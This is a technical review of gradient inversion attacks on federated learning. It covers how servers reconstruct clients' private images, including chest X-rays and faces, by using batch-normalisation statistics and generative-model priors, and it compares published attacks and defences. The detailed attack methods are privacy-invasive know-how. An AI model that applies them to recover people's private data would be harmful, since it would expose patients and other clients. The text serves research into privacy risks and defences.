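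With a face-recognition transformer, Hatamizadeh and colleagues identified the right person among 15,000 for every face in a batch of four and for 75% of a batch of eight. They ran each test once, so the figures represent four of four faces and six of eight. On a ResNet-50, GradViT's advantage mostly disappeared. Its LPIPS was slightly better than GradInversion's (0.454 against 0.484), but its PSNR was worse (11.6 dB against 12.9 dB).

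Other researchers did not reproduce GradInversion's lead. *GIFD* (2023) compares its generative-model attack with earlier methods on ImageNet. In that comparison, GradInversion had a slightly lower PSNR than Geiping and colleagues' attack at all six batch sizes, for example 13.30 dB against 13.66 dB at batch size 8. The 2021 comparison had put GradInversion 1.2 dB ahead. The results may differ because the attacker had different statistics available, or because the 2021 test aligned the images before computing PSNR.

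Clients that train on several batches are harder to attack because their BN statistics change during training. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) adapts the BN term to such clients in medical imaging. The attack starts from a typical image of the right kind, such as a chest X-ray, instead of noise. It recovered images from the clients that the paper classes as high-risk, but the reconstructions became less accurate as the number of local training steps grew.

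Even exact statistics do not guarantee a reconstruction. In 2025 Valadi and colleagues used exact batch statistics to attack two versions of ResNet-18 in training mode. The attack produced recognisable images from the version that applies BN and ReLU before each convolution, but failed on the version that applies them afterwards. The second version became vulnerable when clients computed their gradients in inference mode.

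GradInversion's ResNet-50 also applies BN after each convolution, so the two results appear to conflict. They would agree if GradInversion's gradients came from a network in inference mode, but sources differ on whether they did. Hatamizadeh and colleagues, three of whom also worked on GradInversion, write that earlier attacks assumed fixed BN statistics, while Valadi and colleagues describe GradInversion as an attack on clients with active BN layers.

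Valadi and colleagues also attacked five newer ImageNet models using statistics estimated from other images. At batch size 1, only Swin-T gave a partly recognisable reconstruction. According to *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (2025), attacks on ResNets and ImageNet still give inadequate results unless the attacker has the clients' BN statistics or knows how their data are distributed.

Many federated models have no BN layers to exploit. Kariyappa and colleagues note that BN often lowers accuracy when clients hold different kinds of data, which is common in federated learning. Bouros and Liavas add that developers may leave it out for privacy. Kariyappa and colleagues' attack doesn't use BN statistics, and it recovered images from ImageNet batches of up to 1,024, more than 20 times the largest batch GradInversion handled.

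## Where the attacker gets the normalisation statistics

The BN term is only as good as its reference statistics. The server always has the running statistics of the model it sent out, which describe data from earlier rounds. Anything closer to the client's own batch depends on what the client sends back:

| What the client sends besides the gradient | What the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| The means and variances of its batch | Exact batch statistics |
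| Updated running statistics | A blend of the batch statistics and the old averages, which the attacker can sometimes separate |
| Nothing, and the model has BN layers | The model's averages, or estimates from other images |
| Nothing, and the model has no BN layers | Statistics from another network, or estimates from other images |

### Exact batch statistics

Yin and colleagues justify GradInversion's use of exact batch statistics by pointing to distributed training, where several machines each process part of a batch. With synchronised BN, the machines exchange statistics so that they all normalise by the mean and variance of the whole batch. A federated client processes its batch alone, so it does not need to exchange statistics. Huang and colleagues point out that federated learning works without sharing them.

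Yin and colleagues also ran GradInversion with the averages stored in the network instead of the exact statistics. On eight ImageNet photographs, LPIPS rose from 0.484 to 0.633 and PSNR fell from 12.93 dB to 11.24 dB. Geiping and colleagues' attack, which has no BN term, scored 0.749 and 11.70 dB on the same test. More than half of GradInversion's advantage in LPIPS therefore came from the exact statistics, and without them its PSNR was lower than the older attack's. The stored averages were unusually good substitutes because they came from training on ImageNet, the source of the client's images.

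### Undoing the moving average

A client that returns its whole model also returns the running statistics, which its BN layers have just updated. For the mean of one channel, a training step computes

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = (1-\rho)\,\mu_{\text{old}} + \rho\,\mu_{\text{batch}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the momentum of the BN layer, a setting separate from the optimiser's momentum and usually equal to 0.1. An attacker can use $\mu_{\text{new}}$ directly as the reference, but nine-tenths of it is then the old average. Valadi and colleagues noticed that the server already knows $\mu_{\text{old}}$, because it sent that value to the client. It can therefore solve for the batch mean:

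$$\mu_{\text{batch}} = \frac{\mu_{\text{new}} - (1-\rho)\,\mu_{\text{old}}}{\rho}.$$

Suppose the old running mean is 0.50 and the client's batch has a mean of 0.80. The client sends 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.53. An attacker who takes 0.53 as the reference is off by 0.27. The formula gives 10 × 0.53 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.80, the exact batch mean.

The variance needs one more correction. A BN layer normalises by a variance that divides the squared deviations by $n$, the number of outputs in the channel, but the running average stores a version that divides by $n-1$. The server converts one into the other:

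$$\sigma^2_{\text{batch}} = \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{new}} - (1-\rho)\,\sigma^2_{\text{old}}}{\rho}.$$

For the two outputs (0.2, 0.4), the layer normalises by a variance of 0.01 but records 0.02. If the old running variance is 0.04, the new one is 0.038. Undoing the running average gives 10 × 0.038 − 9 × 0.04 = 0.02, and multiplying by 1/2 gives 0.01. The correction hardly matters when $n$ is large, as with 16 images of 32 × 32 positions each, where $n$ is 16,384.

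The calculation multiplies any error in the client's numbers by ten, so if a client added noise that shifted a running mean by 0.01, the attacker's estimate of the batch mean would be off by 0.1.

Recovering the batch mean from the running mean is also exact only after a single local step. Suppose the client takes two steps, on batches with means of 0.80 and 0.40. The running mean goes from 0.50 to 0.53 and then to 0.517, and the server has only the first and last values. It can compute that 0.09 times the first batch mean plus 0.1 times the second equals 0.112, but means of 0.40 and 0.76 also satisfy this equation. The single-step formula gives 0.67, which is neither batch's mean. The filters also change between steps, so the two means describe the outputs of different filter weights.

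The server must also know the momentum. If the client used 0.2, it would send 0.56, and a server that assumed 0.1 would calculate 1.10 instead of 0.80. The server often has the training configuration. If not, it can try a few common values, since the layers usually share one setting.

Valadi and colleagues compared three sources of reference statistics on a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images, with the client in training mode. They attacked the versions of ResNet-18 that apply BN before each convolution (pre-activation) and after it (post-activation). The table gives the SSIM:

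| Reference statistics | Pre-activation | Post-activation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, from undoing the average | 0.054 | 0.041 |
| Estimated from other images | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| Running statistics as sent | 0.030 | 0.013 |

All six SSIM scores are very low. Their order is the same for both networks, which suggests that better statistics help, but the differences are small and come from a single batch. Valadi and colleagues therefore also judged the images by eye, and only the pre-activation images were recognisable. The scores do not reflect this difference, since post-activation images made with exact statistics score about the same as pre-activation images made with estimated ones.

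Valadi and colleagues also tried several batches of other images to estimate the statistics and kept the one that gave the best reconstruction. A real attacker would lack this advantage, because identifying the best reconstruction requires comparing each one with the original.

### Several local steps on medical images

Hatamizadeh and colleagues used medical images to study attacks on clients whose batch-normalisation (BN) statistics change during training. Their attack starts from the current global model and imitates the client's moving-average update with the same momentum. Its BN term then pulls the guess's statistics towards the running statistics, without undoing the moving average.

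They trained a ResNet-18 to classify chest X-rays as normal or COVID-19 across nine simulated clients. Eight clients had between 8 and 512 images, in batches of 4 or 8. The ninth, which they call the high-risk client, had one image. Geiping and colleagues' attack, which does not track changing statistics, failed even on this client. The new attack recovered a recognisable X-ray, but the best result also needed an average X-ray from a public dataset as a starting point and a rule that the image must be greyscale. Without the starting image, the parts of the anatomy in the reconstruction did not fit together.

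Chest X-rays all look alike, which makes SSIM misleading. The public starting image already scored 0.37 against the high-risk client's X-ray, before the attack had used any gradient. Hatamizadeh and colleagues therefore measure how much closer the reconstruction is to the original than the starting image was:

$$\text{relative leakage} = \frac{\text{SSIM(original, reconstruction)} - \text{SSIM(original, starting image)}}{\text{SSIM(original, starting image)}}.$$

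A positive value means the attack extracted something beyond the starting image. Only the high-risk client had a clearly positive value. SSIM values from different datasets are not comparable. Hatamizadeh and colleagues note that an X-ray can be unrecognisable at an SSIM of about 0.5, whereas the CIFAR-10 images of Valadi and colleagues were recognisable at about 0.05.

More local steps weakened the attack because the estimated BN statistics drifted further from the true values. But the attack also failed against a client that took only one step per round, with all eight of its images in a single batch. Its reconstructions were no closer to the originals than the starting image was. For that client, undoing the average would have given the attacker exact statistics, which might have made the attack stronger.

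Reconstructions from late in training began to look like real chest X-rays, even for clients with many images, but none matched an X-ray in the training data. They show what the model had learned about X-rays in general rather than any particular patient's scan.

### Only the model's averages

Huang and colleagues tested an attacker who receives no statistics from individual batches. In their scenario, clients keep their running statistics private during training and release only the final averages at the end. A server that stored the earlier gradients can then go back and attack them. Huang and colleagues compared three attackers:

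- **Exact:** the attacker normalises the guess with the client's own batch statistics.
- **Proxy:** the attacker normalises the guess with the final averages, as if they were the client's batch statistics.
- **Inferred:** the attacker normalises the guess with the guess's own statistics, as a client in training mode does, and uses the averages only as the target of a BN term.

Valadi and colleagues use the word "proxy" differently, for statistics estimated from other images.

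The two-pixel image (0.2, 0.4) from the explanation of BN shows why the proxy attacker does badly. Its mean is 0.3 and its variance is 0.01, so the client's BN layer outputs (−1, 1). Suppose the proxy attacker normalises with an average mean of 0.3 and an average variance of 0.04. The true image then gives (−0.5, 0.5), which does not reproduce the client's gradient. The best match is (0.1, 0.5), which has twice the contrast. The inferred attacker gets the correct output from the true image, so the gradient match is perfect.

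The attacker who infers the statistics can still recover the wrong values, because (0.1, 0.5) also normalises to (−1, 1) and fits the averages better. In a real network, though, later layers and finer detail provide more evidence about the image. The attacker who uses proxy statistics makes a normalisation error at every BN layer, so even the true image may match the gradient poorly.

The results agree with this. On a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images, the proxy attacker's reconstructions were poor. The inferred attacker's were much better, though they lacked some details that the exact attacker recovered. On a set of 50 CIFAR-10 images, Huang and colleagues also compared the exact attacker with one who knew the labels but not the batch statistics:

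| Batch size | Average LPIPS, exact statistics | Average LPIPS, no batch statistics | Best image, exact statistics | Best image, no batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The average differences are modest. Another table in the paper gives the exact attacker's score at batch size 16 as 0.45 instead of 0.41, so the gap there may be only half as large. The difference is larger for the best-reconstructed image in each test. These images matter most for privacy, because an attack succeeds if it recovers even one clear picture from a batch.

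The difference was much clearer for high-resolution images. Huang and colleagues recovered a recognisable picture from the gradient of a single ImageNet photograph when they used exact statistics, but the reconstruction was unrecognisable without them, even when the attacker inferred the statistics. They chose the photograph that the attack reconstructed best and kept the best of five runs, so bad luck does not explain the failure.

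This result is worse for the attacker than the one Yin and colleagues reported, where GradInversion still reached an LPIPS of 0.633 with stored averages on a batch of eight. But the attacks differ. Huang and colleagues added a BN term to Geiping and colleagues' attack because GradInversion's code was not yet available, and their version does not use consensus between runs.

### Clients in inference mode

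If a client trains in inference mode, it normalises with the running statistics that the server sent. An attacking server can therefore normalise its guess with the same statistics and does not have to estimate them.

The gradient is also easier to follow in inference mode. Suppose the image is again (0.2, 0.4), with a stored mean of 0.3 and a stored variance of 0.04. If the second pixel rises to 0.6, the output in inference mode changes from (−0.5, 0.5) to (−0.5, 1.5), so the second output moves in proportion to the pixel. In training mode the output stays at (−1, 1) because the mean and variance change along with the pixel, so the attacker gets no signal about the change.

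In larger images, training mode hides only some changes in this way, but it still makes every output of a channel depend on every position. Correcting one part of the guess therefore disturbs the match elsewhere. Valadi and colleagues attribute the resistance of the post-activation ResNet-18 in training mode to this dependence.

Freezing the BN layers has opposite effects on privacy. The running statistics no longer change, so the server cannot work out the batch statistics from them, but it no longer needs the batch statistics, and the gradient becomes easier to invert. Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that training without updating BN statistics is uncommon in modern deep learning, and they conclude that earlier studies probably exaggerated the risk by assuming frozen statistics.

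### Models without BN layers

GradViT, the attack on vision transformers by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, takes its reference statistics from a separate ResNet-50. The attacker can download such a network, and the client contributes nothing to these statistics.

Using the borrowed statistics from the start made the images slightly worse, even though it reduced the distance to the client's gradient from 4.19 to 3.13. An attacker who checked only the gradient match would have thought this version was better.

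Hatamizadeh and colleagues call the prior from their borrowed network universal, because the network was trained on ImageNet but also worked for an attack on photographs of faces. However, they measured the contribution of the statistics only on ImageNet photographs, so the size of the benefit for faces is unknown. Valadi and colleagues object that such a prior contains knowledge about the client's kind of data, which a server in a privacy-sensitive project may not have. This objection is weak for everyday photographs, since public networks trained on them are easy to find, but stronger for unusual medical scans.

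The attacker can instead estimate statistics for the client's own model. Most transformers use layer normalisation (LN). According to *Experimenting with Normalization Layers in Federated Learning on non-IID scenarios* (2023), LN computes its mean and variance from one input alone, in both training and inference. The model therefore stores no running statistics.

Valadi and colleagues run other images through the client's model and record one mean and one variance for each LN layer. A ViT-B/16 has 25 LN layers, which gives 50 numbers, compared with 53,120 from the separate ResNet-50 that GradViT uses. This difference may help explain why they recovered almost nothing from a ViT-B/16 with a single ImageNet image, while GradViT recovered detailed pictures from a batch of eight. GradViT's penalty on jumps between patches could also have contributed.

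### What a client can withhold or replace

The simplest protection is to keep the BN statistics on the client. Huang and colleagues recommend using BN layers without sharing the batch's statistics, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues report in their medical study that withholding them makes the attack fail. The evidence for complete failure is weak, because the attack they show failing, from Geiping and colleagues, does not try to infer the missing statistics. Huang and colleagues still recovered CIFAR-10 images with an attack that infers them, and the statistics that Valadi and colleagues estimated worked slightly better than the running statistics a client would have sent.

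Clients may also keep BN local to improve accuracy. Hospitals that treat similar patients can still have scanners that produce images with different brightness and contrast. In *FedBN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), each client keeps its BN layers, including the learned scaling and shifting, and the server averages only the rest of the model. Each hospital's BN layers can then adjust for its own scanner. On a benchmark of digit images and three real-world datasets, FedBN was more accurate than FedAvg and a variant of FedAvg designed for uneven data. Li and colleagues also proved that it converges faster in a simplified two-layer network.

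FedBN should also make gradient matching harder, because once clients have updated their own BN layers, the server no longer has the exact model that any client runs. Hatamizadeh and colleagues note the drawback that training does not produce one common model. A hospital that joins later needs BN layers suited to its own images before it can use the shared weights.

Developers can also replace BN. Group normalisation (GN) divides the channels into groups and computes a mean and variance for each group within a single image. LN is the case with one group. Neither keeps running statistics, so the client has none to send. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy this costs:

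- *Why Batch Normalization Damage Federated Learning on Non-IID Data?* (2023) compared a ResNet-20 that uses BN, trained with an algorithm called FedTAN, with one that uses GN and ordinary FedAvg. On CIFAR-10, the BN version reached 89.3% and the GN version 86.0% when clients held similar data. With dissimilar data, the figures were 86.7% and 79.0%. Adding momentum to the optimiser narrowed the gaps to 2.9 and 5.0 percentage points.
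- *The Non-IID Data Quagmire of Decentralized Machine Learning* (2019) found that BN lost accuracy on dissimilar data even when clients synchronised fully, while GN reached 79.2%, as good as its result on similar data.
- *Rethinking Normalization Methods in Federated Learning* (2022) compared several normalisation layers under FedAvg on dissimilar CIFAR-10 data, with ten local epochs, and found LN the best.

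These results are compatible if the difference comes from the baseline. GN appears to lose considerable accuracy compared with BN trained with a special algorithm, but replacing ordinary BN may not reduce accuracy on dissimilar data and may even improve it.

It is uncertain whether replacing batch normalisation (BN) improves privacy. GradViT's best results come from a model that uses layer normalisation. Removing normalisation, or normalising with fixed values, may be worse for privacy than keeping BN. Huang and colleagues had criticised earlier attacks for assuming that the attacker knows the batch's normalisation statistics, and they point out that this assumption holds when the client's batch no longer affects the normalisation.

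Withholding part of the gradient is another possible defence for transformers. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues left out the gradients of the last four of ViT-B/16's twelve layers, GradViT's LPIPS worsened from 0.295 to 0.598, compared with 0.412 when they left out the first four. The server needs the gradients to train those layers, so a client would have to encrypt them rather than leave them out.

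These tests cover only gradient matching, not closed-form methods such as the peeling attack of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, which solves for the images directly and can confirm that each one is correct without having the original.

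## Searching inside a generative adversarial network

A generative model captures what whole images look like, whereas batch-normalisation statistics reduce a batch of images to a set of averages. The generative model is separate from the client's model, so an attacker can use it against any image classifier.

Most of these attacks use a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained together. The generator turns a latent vector of random numbers into an image. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from the real ones in a training set, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. After enough training, the attacker needs only the generator, which turns almost any typical latent vector into a plausible image of the kind in the training set.

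### Replacing pixels with a latent vector

An ordinary gradient-matching attack adjusts every pixel of a guessed image. With a generator $G$, the attacker adjusts the latent vector $z$ instead, and the guess is always the image $G(z)$:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_{z}\; D\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(G(z),y),\, g\big) + \lambda R(z), \qquad \hat{x} = G(\hat{z}).$$

The term $R$ keeps $z$ similar to the random vectors the generator received in training, because unusual latent vectors give images with visible flaws. Some generators also take a class label as input, so the attacker can supply the label recovered from the last layer's gradient and search only images of that class.

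A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values. Searching for a latent vector of 512 numbers instead leaves 294 times fewer unknowns. For a batch of eight images, the attacker has to find 4,096 numbers instead of 1.2 million. The number of unknowns depends on the generator. The small DCGAN uses 100 numbers, while attackers who use StyleGAN often adjust a separate set of 512 numbers at each of 16 points in the network, or 8,192 in all.

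A generator can rule out false images that fit the gradient, as the earlier two-pixel example shows. The client's image is (0.2, 0.3) and its gradient is (0.04, 0.06). Suppose the right pixel is always 0.1 brighter than the left one in this kind of image, and a generator has learned to turn a single number $z$ into $(z, z+0.1)$. The gradient of a generated image is $(z^2, z^2+0.1z)$, which equals (0.04, 0.06) only when $z$ is 0.2. The generator cannot produce the false answer (−0.2, −0.3) or the other multiples of the true image, which all fit perfectly under the cosine distance.

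The generator also filters each step of the search. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, studied this in model inversion, a related attack that reconstructs typical members of a class from a trained model without any client's gradient. Let $J$ be the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each latent number, and let $v$ be the change in the pixels that would reduce the loss fastest. A small step in the latent vector changes the image in the direction $JJ^\top v$, which contains only changes the generator can make. In the example, both pixels rise at the same rate as $z$, so a change of (0.3, −0.1) becomes (0.2, 0.2) and the right pixel stays 0.1 brighter. Peng and colleagues found that $v$ is mostly noise and lines up with the generator's images only slightly better than a random direction does. They did not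 test gradient inversion, but its steps pass through the generator in the same way.

The drawback is that the search cannot return an image outside the generator's range. If the client's image is (0.3, 0.2), its gradient is (0.09, 0.06). The generator's closest match is (0.245, 0.345), at a squared gradient distance of 0.0015. This image looks like the training images but is brighter on the opposite side from the client's image. The attacker could notice that the distance is not zero, but if the client had added noise to the gradient, even the true image would not match exactly.

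### GIAS: adjusting the generator's weights

Jeon, Kim and colleagues proposed a way round this limit in *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (2021). They noticed that a latent search finds a plausible image quickly and then stops improving, because the generator cannot produce the exact photograph. Their attack, GIAS, therefore has two stages:

1. Start from a random latent vector for each image in the batch, and adjust the latent vectors while the generator's weights stay fixed.
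2. Make a separate copy of the generator for each image, and adjust the weights of each copy while the latent vectors stay fixed.

They repeat the attack from four random starts and keep the result with the lowest loss.

Suppose the small generator has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and produces $(az, z+b)$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$ after training. For the image (0.3, 0.2), the first stage ends at $z = 0.245$. The second stage can then reproduce the image exactly by raising $a$ to about 1.22 and lowering $b$ to about −0.045. But with both weights free, the generator can produce any pair of pixels, so the prior now acts mainly through the starting point. Jeon and colleagues therefore adjust the weights last, since adjusting them first or together with the latent vector would lose the benefit of having few unknowns.

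They tested the stages on batches of four ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with an untrained ResNet-18 and a StyleGAN2 generator trained on ImageNet:

| What the attack adjusts | PSNR | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 13.78 dB | 0.438 |
| Latent vector | 14.27 dB | 0.323 |
| Weights of an untrained generator | 14.70 dB | 0.512 |
| Latent vector, then weights (GIAS) | 15.58 dB | 0.302 |
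| Pixels, with exact BN statistics | 15.52 dB | 0.365 |
| GIAS, with exact BN statistics | 16.31 dB | 0.286 |

The latent search improved LPIPS much more than PSNR, so its images look more natural but are only slightly more accurate. An untrained generator gave about half of GIAS's 1.8 dB gain in PSNR. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the structure of such a network favours natural images even before training. However, the untrained generator had the worst LPIPS in the table.

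GIAS did about as well as a pixel attack with exact BN statistics, without needing any information about the particular batch. It also held up better as batches grew. At batch size 32, its average PSNR was close to the pixel attack's at batch size 4, while the advantage of BN statistics had almost disappeared. Jeon and colleagues explain that the information in the statistics is shared among all the images, whereas the generator helps with each image separately.

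These averages come from ten samples, and the generator's training data and the client's photographs both came from ImageNet. The gain was larger on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, which vary less than images from ImageNet's thousand classes. On FFHQ, even the latent search alone clearly beat the pixel attack.

### Learning the generator from gradients

An attacker may not have suitable images for training a generator. Jeon and colleagues tried to train one from the clients' gradients alone, with a method called GIML:

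1. Start with random generator weights.
2. Choose several of the gradients that clients have sent. For each one, search for the latent vectors whose images match it best, with a penalty on large values, since the search easily diverges when the generator is untrained.
3. Adjust a single shared set of weights for a few steps to reduce the total mismatch over all these gradients.
4. Move the generator part of the way towards the new weights, and repeat from step 2.

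Jeon and colleagues simulated 200 clients that each took part in four rounds, sending gradients computed from face photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. As training went on, the generator began to turn random latent vectors into images that looked like faces. They then set 95% of the gradient entries to zero to make the attack harder. GIAS had a higher average PSNR with the learned generator than with one trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, or with no trained generator. With the CIFAR-10 generator, latent search alone failed completely.

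This test shows that an attacker can build the prior during federated learning, but the conditions were favourable because small photographs of faces are all alike and the server received each client's gradient separately. A server that collects many gradients may not even need a generator. Jeon and colleagues observed the gradients of a client with only eight images over many steps and, by matching all the gradients at once, eventually recovered the images almost perfectly.

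### GGL: testing defences

A defence that degrades the gradient removes information that a generator might replace. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage*, built an attack called GGL (generative gradient leakage) to test four such defences:

- Additive noise: the client adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the gradient.
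- Clipping: the client shortens the gradient to a maximum length.
- Sparsification: the client sets the smallest 90% of the entries to zero.
- Soteria: the client removes the 80% of features in one fully connected layer that would help a reconstruction most.

GGL first recovers the label with the sign rule. It then estimates the defence from the gradient. The length of each layer's gradient gives the clipping limit, the share of non-zero entries gives the amount of sparsification, and the positions of the zeros in the protected layer show which features Soteria removed. GGL applies the same changes to its own gradients before comparing them with the observed one, and searches only over the latent vector.

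The search uses CMA-ES, which draws many random latent vectors, scores them and shifts the next draw towards the best ones. Ordinary optimisers such as Adam follow the slope of the loss and can get stuck. On ImageNet with the generator BigGAN, Adam recovered little beyond the class and had an LPIPS of 0.798, against 0.574 for CMA-ES (lower is better). On small, neatly aligned faces with a simpler generator, Adam did better (0.144 against 0.214).

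In Li and colleagues' tests, earlier attacks mostly returned noise when the client used a defence, while GGL returned clean images. On the face photographs, with additive noise as the defence, GGL reached an LPIPS of 0.191, against 0.826 for Geiping and colleagues' attack. The exception was clipping, which changes only the gradient's length. Geiping and colleagues' attack uses the cosine distance, which ignores length, so it beat GGL on PSNR in that test.

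*GIFD* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) later ran these attacks on ImageNet images of 64 × 64 pixels and gave all of them GGL's method of imitating the defence. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels, and the last row is the attack that Fang and colleagues propose:

| Attack | No defence | Noise | Clipping | Sparsification | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | 17.08 | 11.07 | 16.44 | 12.08 | 9.19 |
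| GGL | 13.39 | 12.76 | 12.79 | 12.68 | 12.84 |
| GIAS | 17.49 | 12.54 | 17.94 | 15.17 | 16.82 |
| GIFD | 20.05 | 13.26 | 18.90 | 16.02 | 18.32 |

GGL's PSNR hardly changes from one column to the next, and is less than 1 dB higher without a defence. GGL therefore appears to use little of the gradient's detail even when all of it is available, which may be why it seems to resist every defence. Without a defence, its PSNR is nearly 4 dB below that of an attack with no generator.

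GIAS and GIFD use more of the gradient, so their scores depend on how much of it the defence leaves intact. Both stay well above the pixel attack under sparsification and Soteria, which suggests that these defences leave much usable information in the gradient. Noise of this strength reduces every attack to about 13 dB or less. Jeon and colleagues also found that noise of 0.1 removes most of the generator's advantage, whereas GIAS with noise of 0.01 still beat a pixel attack on a clean gradient. Strong noise also slows training of the shared model.

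### GIFD: searching the middle layers

GIFD searches a middle ground between the latent vector and the weights. A generator builds an image in stages, and each stage produces a set of features that the next one refines. These features hold more detail than the latent vector, so changing them directly gives access to images that no latent vector would produce. GIFD works through the stages in order:

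1. Find the best latent vector, as in the first stage of GIAS.
2. Run it through the first part of the generator to get a set of features.
3. Adjust these features to improve the gradient match, but limit the total amount by which they may move from their starting values.
4. Pass the result through the next part of the generator, and repeat step 3 there.
5. Stop at a chosen layer, and return the image from whichever stage matched the gradient best.

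The limit in step 3 keeps the images realistic. Fang and colleagues found that searching too few layers misses detail, while searching too many gives images that match the gradient better but resemble the originals less. They stopped at the ninth of BigGAN's 12 intermediate layers and the fourth of StyleGAN2's seven, based on the PSNR on separate images. A real attacker could choose the stopping point this way only with images similar to the client's.

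On single ImageNet images, GIFD averaged 2.6 dB more than GIAS, with an LPIPS of 0.156 against 0.254 for GIAS. The lead was smaller on faces, where GIFD scored 21.34 dB and GIAS 20.18 dB. Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to BigGAN's size, since a generator with more weights gives GIAS a larger space to search. GIFD also avoids storing a separate copy of the generator for every image.

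GIFD's advantage shrinks when images are batched. Its PSNR on ImageNet fell from 20.62 dB for a single image to 16.75 dB for a batch of two and 13.81 dB for a batch of 32. At 32 images, GIAS reached 13.61 dB and the pixel attack reached 12.08 dB. The batches in these tests had no repeated labels.

### GI-SMN and other recent attacks

The full title of *GI-SMN* describes an attack "without Prior Knowledge". Here this means that the attacker has no BN statistics, no similar image to start from and no generator trained on the clients' own data, and does not alter the model. The attack still depends on a StyleGAN-XL generator trained on ImageNet, and it uses the true labels, a total variation (TV) penalty, an L2 penalty and a penalty that pulls the images towards their average. All of these are priors by the usual definition, and the generator is a strong one.

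GI-SMN uses a latent vector of only 64 numbers. Its reported score on batches of four images from TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, is 31.84 dB, compared with 28.36 dB for GIAS and 17.32 dB for Geiping and colleagues' attack. Its reported score on faces is 29.07 dB. Both scores are far higher than the 14.27 dB that Jeon and colleagues obtained from latent search alone.

Part of the difference comes from the smaller images, which were 32 × 32 pixels. GIAS also did much better in this test than in its own paper. The generator's training set and the test images both came from ImageNet, and the paper does not describe keeping them apart, so overlap may explain another part of the difference, though it would not explain the result on faces. An error of about 3% per pixel is surprisingly small for an image determined by 64 numbers, so the result needs replication before it can count as evidence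 about latent search in general.

Later attacks target clients that fine-tune a large pretrained model with LoRA, which trains only a few small added matrices. The server then receives far fewer gradient entries than usual, so a smaller search space is more useful. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* attacks vision transformers in this setting by searching over the latent vector of a generator trained on public images. Guo and colleagues adjusted a generator's weights instead. They recovered small images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of celebrity faces, but not full-size ImageNet photographs. Smaller pretrained models leaked less, probably because their added matrices have fewer entries.

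Guo and colleagues are sceptical of weight search in general. They tested CI-Net and found that it worked only when the client's model used the sigmoid activation, which few current models do. They attribute this to sigmoid being nearly linear between −2 and 2, where most inputs to the activation lie. Their conclusion may not extend to GIAS, which begins with a latent search in a trained generator and beat pixel attacks on a ResNet-18, a network that normally uses ReLU.

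### When the client's data differ

All these attacks assume that the generator's training images resemble the client's. Du and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because clients do not have to disclose what their data look like. A server can sometimes guess, however. For example, if it knows that the clients hold photographs of faces, it can train a generator on a public collection such as FFHQ. *GUIDE* (2025) also describes matching data as a basic assumption of these attacks, and says the attacks often need extra fine-tuning for each image.

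Du and colleagues tested the assumption with an attack that follows GIAS's two stages, using a BigGAN generator trained on ImageNet. They attacked ordinary ImageNet photographs and images from four other sources: scenes with complex backgrounds, close-ups of textures, unusual objects, and drawings and paintings. In each pair of images with similar labels that they compared, the ImageNet image had a much lower LPIPS than the other. For example, the attack reconstructed separate, transparent bubbles better than dense blue ones, and photographs of guitars better than paintings or cartoons of them.

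Fang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They attacked images of guitars, elephants and horses in three styles, with 15 images per style and a generator trained on ImageNet photographs. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels:

| Style | Pixels only (Geiping and colleagues) | GGL | GIAS | GIFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 15.66 | 12.92 | 20.45 | 21.93 |
| Paintings | 18.35 | 12.80 | 17.28 | 19.33 |
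| Cartoons | 15.88 | 11.03 | 19.02 | 22.81 |

GIFD did best in every style, and Fang and colleagues conclude that attackers can safely drop the assumption of matching data. However, Du and colleagues compared familiar images with unfamiliar ones, while Fang and colleagues compared attacks with and without a generator on the same unfamiliar images. A poorly matched generator can do worse than a well-matched one and still be better than none, though on paintings GIAS did worse than an attack with no generator.

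Fang and colleagues' test was also mild, because ImageNet contains guitars, elephants and horses, so only the style was new to the generator. Guo and colleagues ran GGL with an ImageNet generator on CIFAR-100, whose images and classes differ more from ImageNet's, and the results did not show the right kind of object. *CENSOR* counts only one GAN-based attack that addresses cases where the generator's training data differs in kind from the client's data.

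### Convincing pictures of the wrong thing

A failed pixel attack usually returns visible noise. A generator turns almost every latent vector into a clean picture, so a failed attack that uses one can look successful. In Li and colleagues' tests on protected gradients, GGL returned faces of different people, who often shared the original's hair style, hair colour, skin colour and head position. It also got the gender right, but gender was the label in that task, so the attacker could recover it from the last layer before the search began.

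Similar errors occurred with ImageNet photographs. In one, the reconstructed object faced a different way from the original. In another, a person standing with a Bernese mountain dog was missing from the reconstruction, probably because few training photographs of that breed include people. Du and colleagues found that reconstructed clocks kept their outline but did not show the correct time. An investigator relying on such images could identify the wrong person or read the wrong time, with no visible sign of the mistake.

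Standard scores do not always reveal these errors. When Fang and colleagues added strong noise to gradients from face photographs, GGL had the highest PSNR of any attack, at 14.90 dB against 13.71 dB for GIFD. They explain that GGL still produced well-formed faces, which were quite different from the originals but scored fairly well because faces resemble one another. Yin and colleagues' earlier comparison with a BigGAN search suggested that LPIPS can overrate a realistic image of the wrong thing even more than PSNR does. Guo and colleagues therefore consider PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS unsuitable for judging latent-space attacks, and compare the images by eye.

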